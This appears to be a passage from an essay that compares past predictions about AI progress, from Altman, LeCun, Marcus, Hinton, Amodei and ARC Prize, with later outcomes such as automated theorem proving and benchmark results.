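In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence. That May, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, argued more specifically that even if nobody invented a better algorithm, companies could collect enough data on each kind of office work to automate most of it within about five years. On this view, models don't need to generalize like people, because developers can train them on almost every valuable task.

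The experiments on reinforcement learning give this plan some support. Models improve a great deal when training includes the right problems at the right difficulty, and they often already have the necessary skills in weak form. But for many jobs, no program can score the work, and some jobs change in response to the worker's actions. Customers also notice failures in cases that nobody collected for training. Waymo had years of driving data and still needed a software update after one large power cut.

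### Earlier predictions

In January 2022, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models answered such questions correctly within about a year. Correct answers don't show that a model could control a robot's hand, but LeCun's claim was only about learning this fact from text.

Marcus's record is harder to judge. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he doubted that making networks larger would produce reliable reasoning. Models have improved enormously since then, but much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools, so both he and his critics can claim support. Later that year he offered Elon Musk a bet on five things AI would not do by 2029, including translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer could check and working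 as a competent cook in any kitchen. The Lean proofs of 2026 put the first prediction in doubt, although the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work show that translation isn't yet fully reliable. No robot has come close to doing the cooking task.

ARC Prize predicted in December 2025 that ARC-AGI-3 would require new ideas. Within six months of the test's release, the best system scored almost 100%. OpenAI has not described Astra's training in enough detail to show whether it used a new idea, but the part outsiders can examine, memory management, is mostly good engineering.

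Optimistic predictions about AI have often been too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, said that people should stop training radiologists because machine-learning models would outperform them within five or ten years. Models did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists and often can't find enough of them. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, which was wrong for the software industry as a whole.

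Amodei did better with a prediction from October 2024. He wrote that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026 and listed proving unsolved mathematical theorems among its abilities. AI systems now prove such theorems. His full definition also required a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and the evidence from biology and from research without a proof checker is much more limited.
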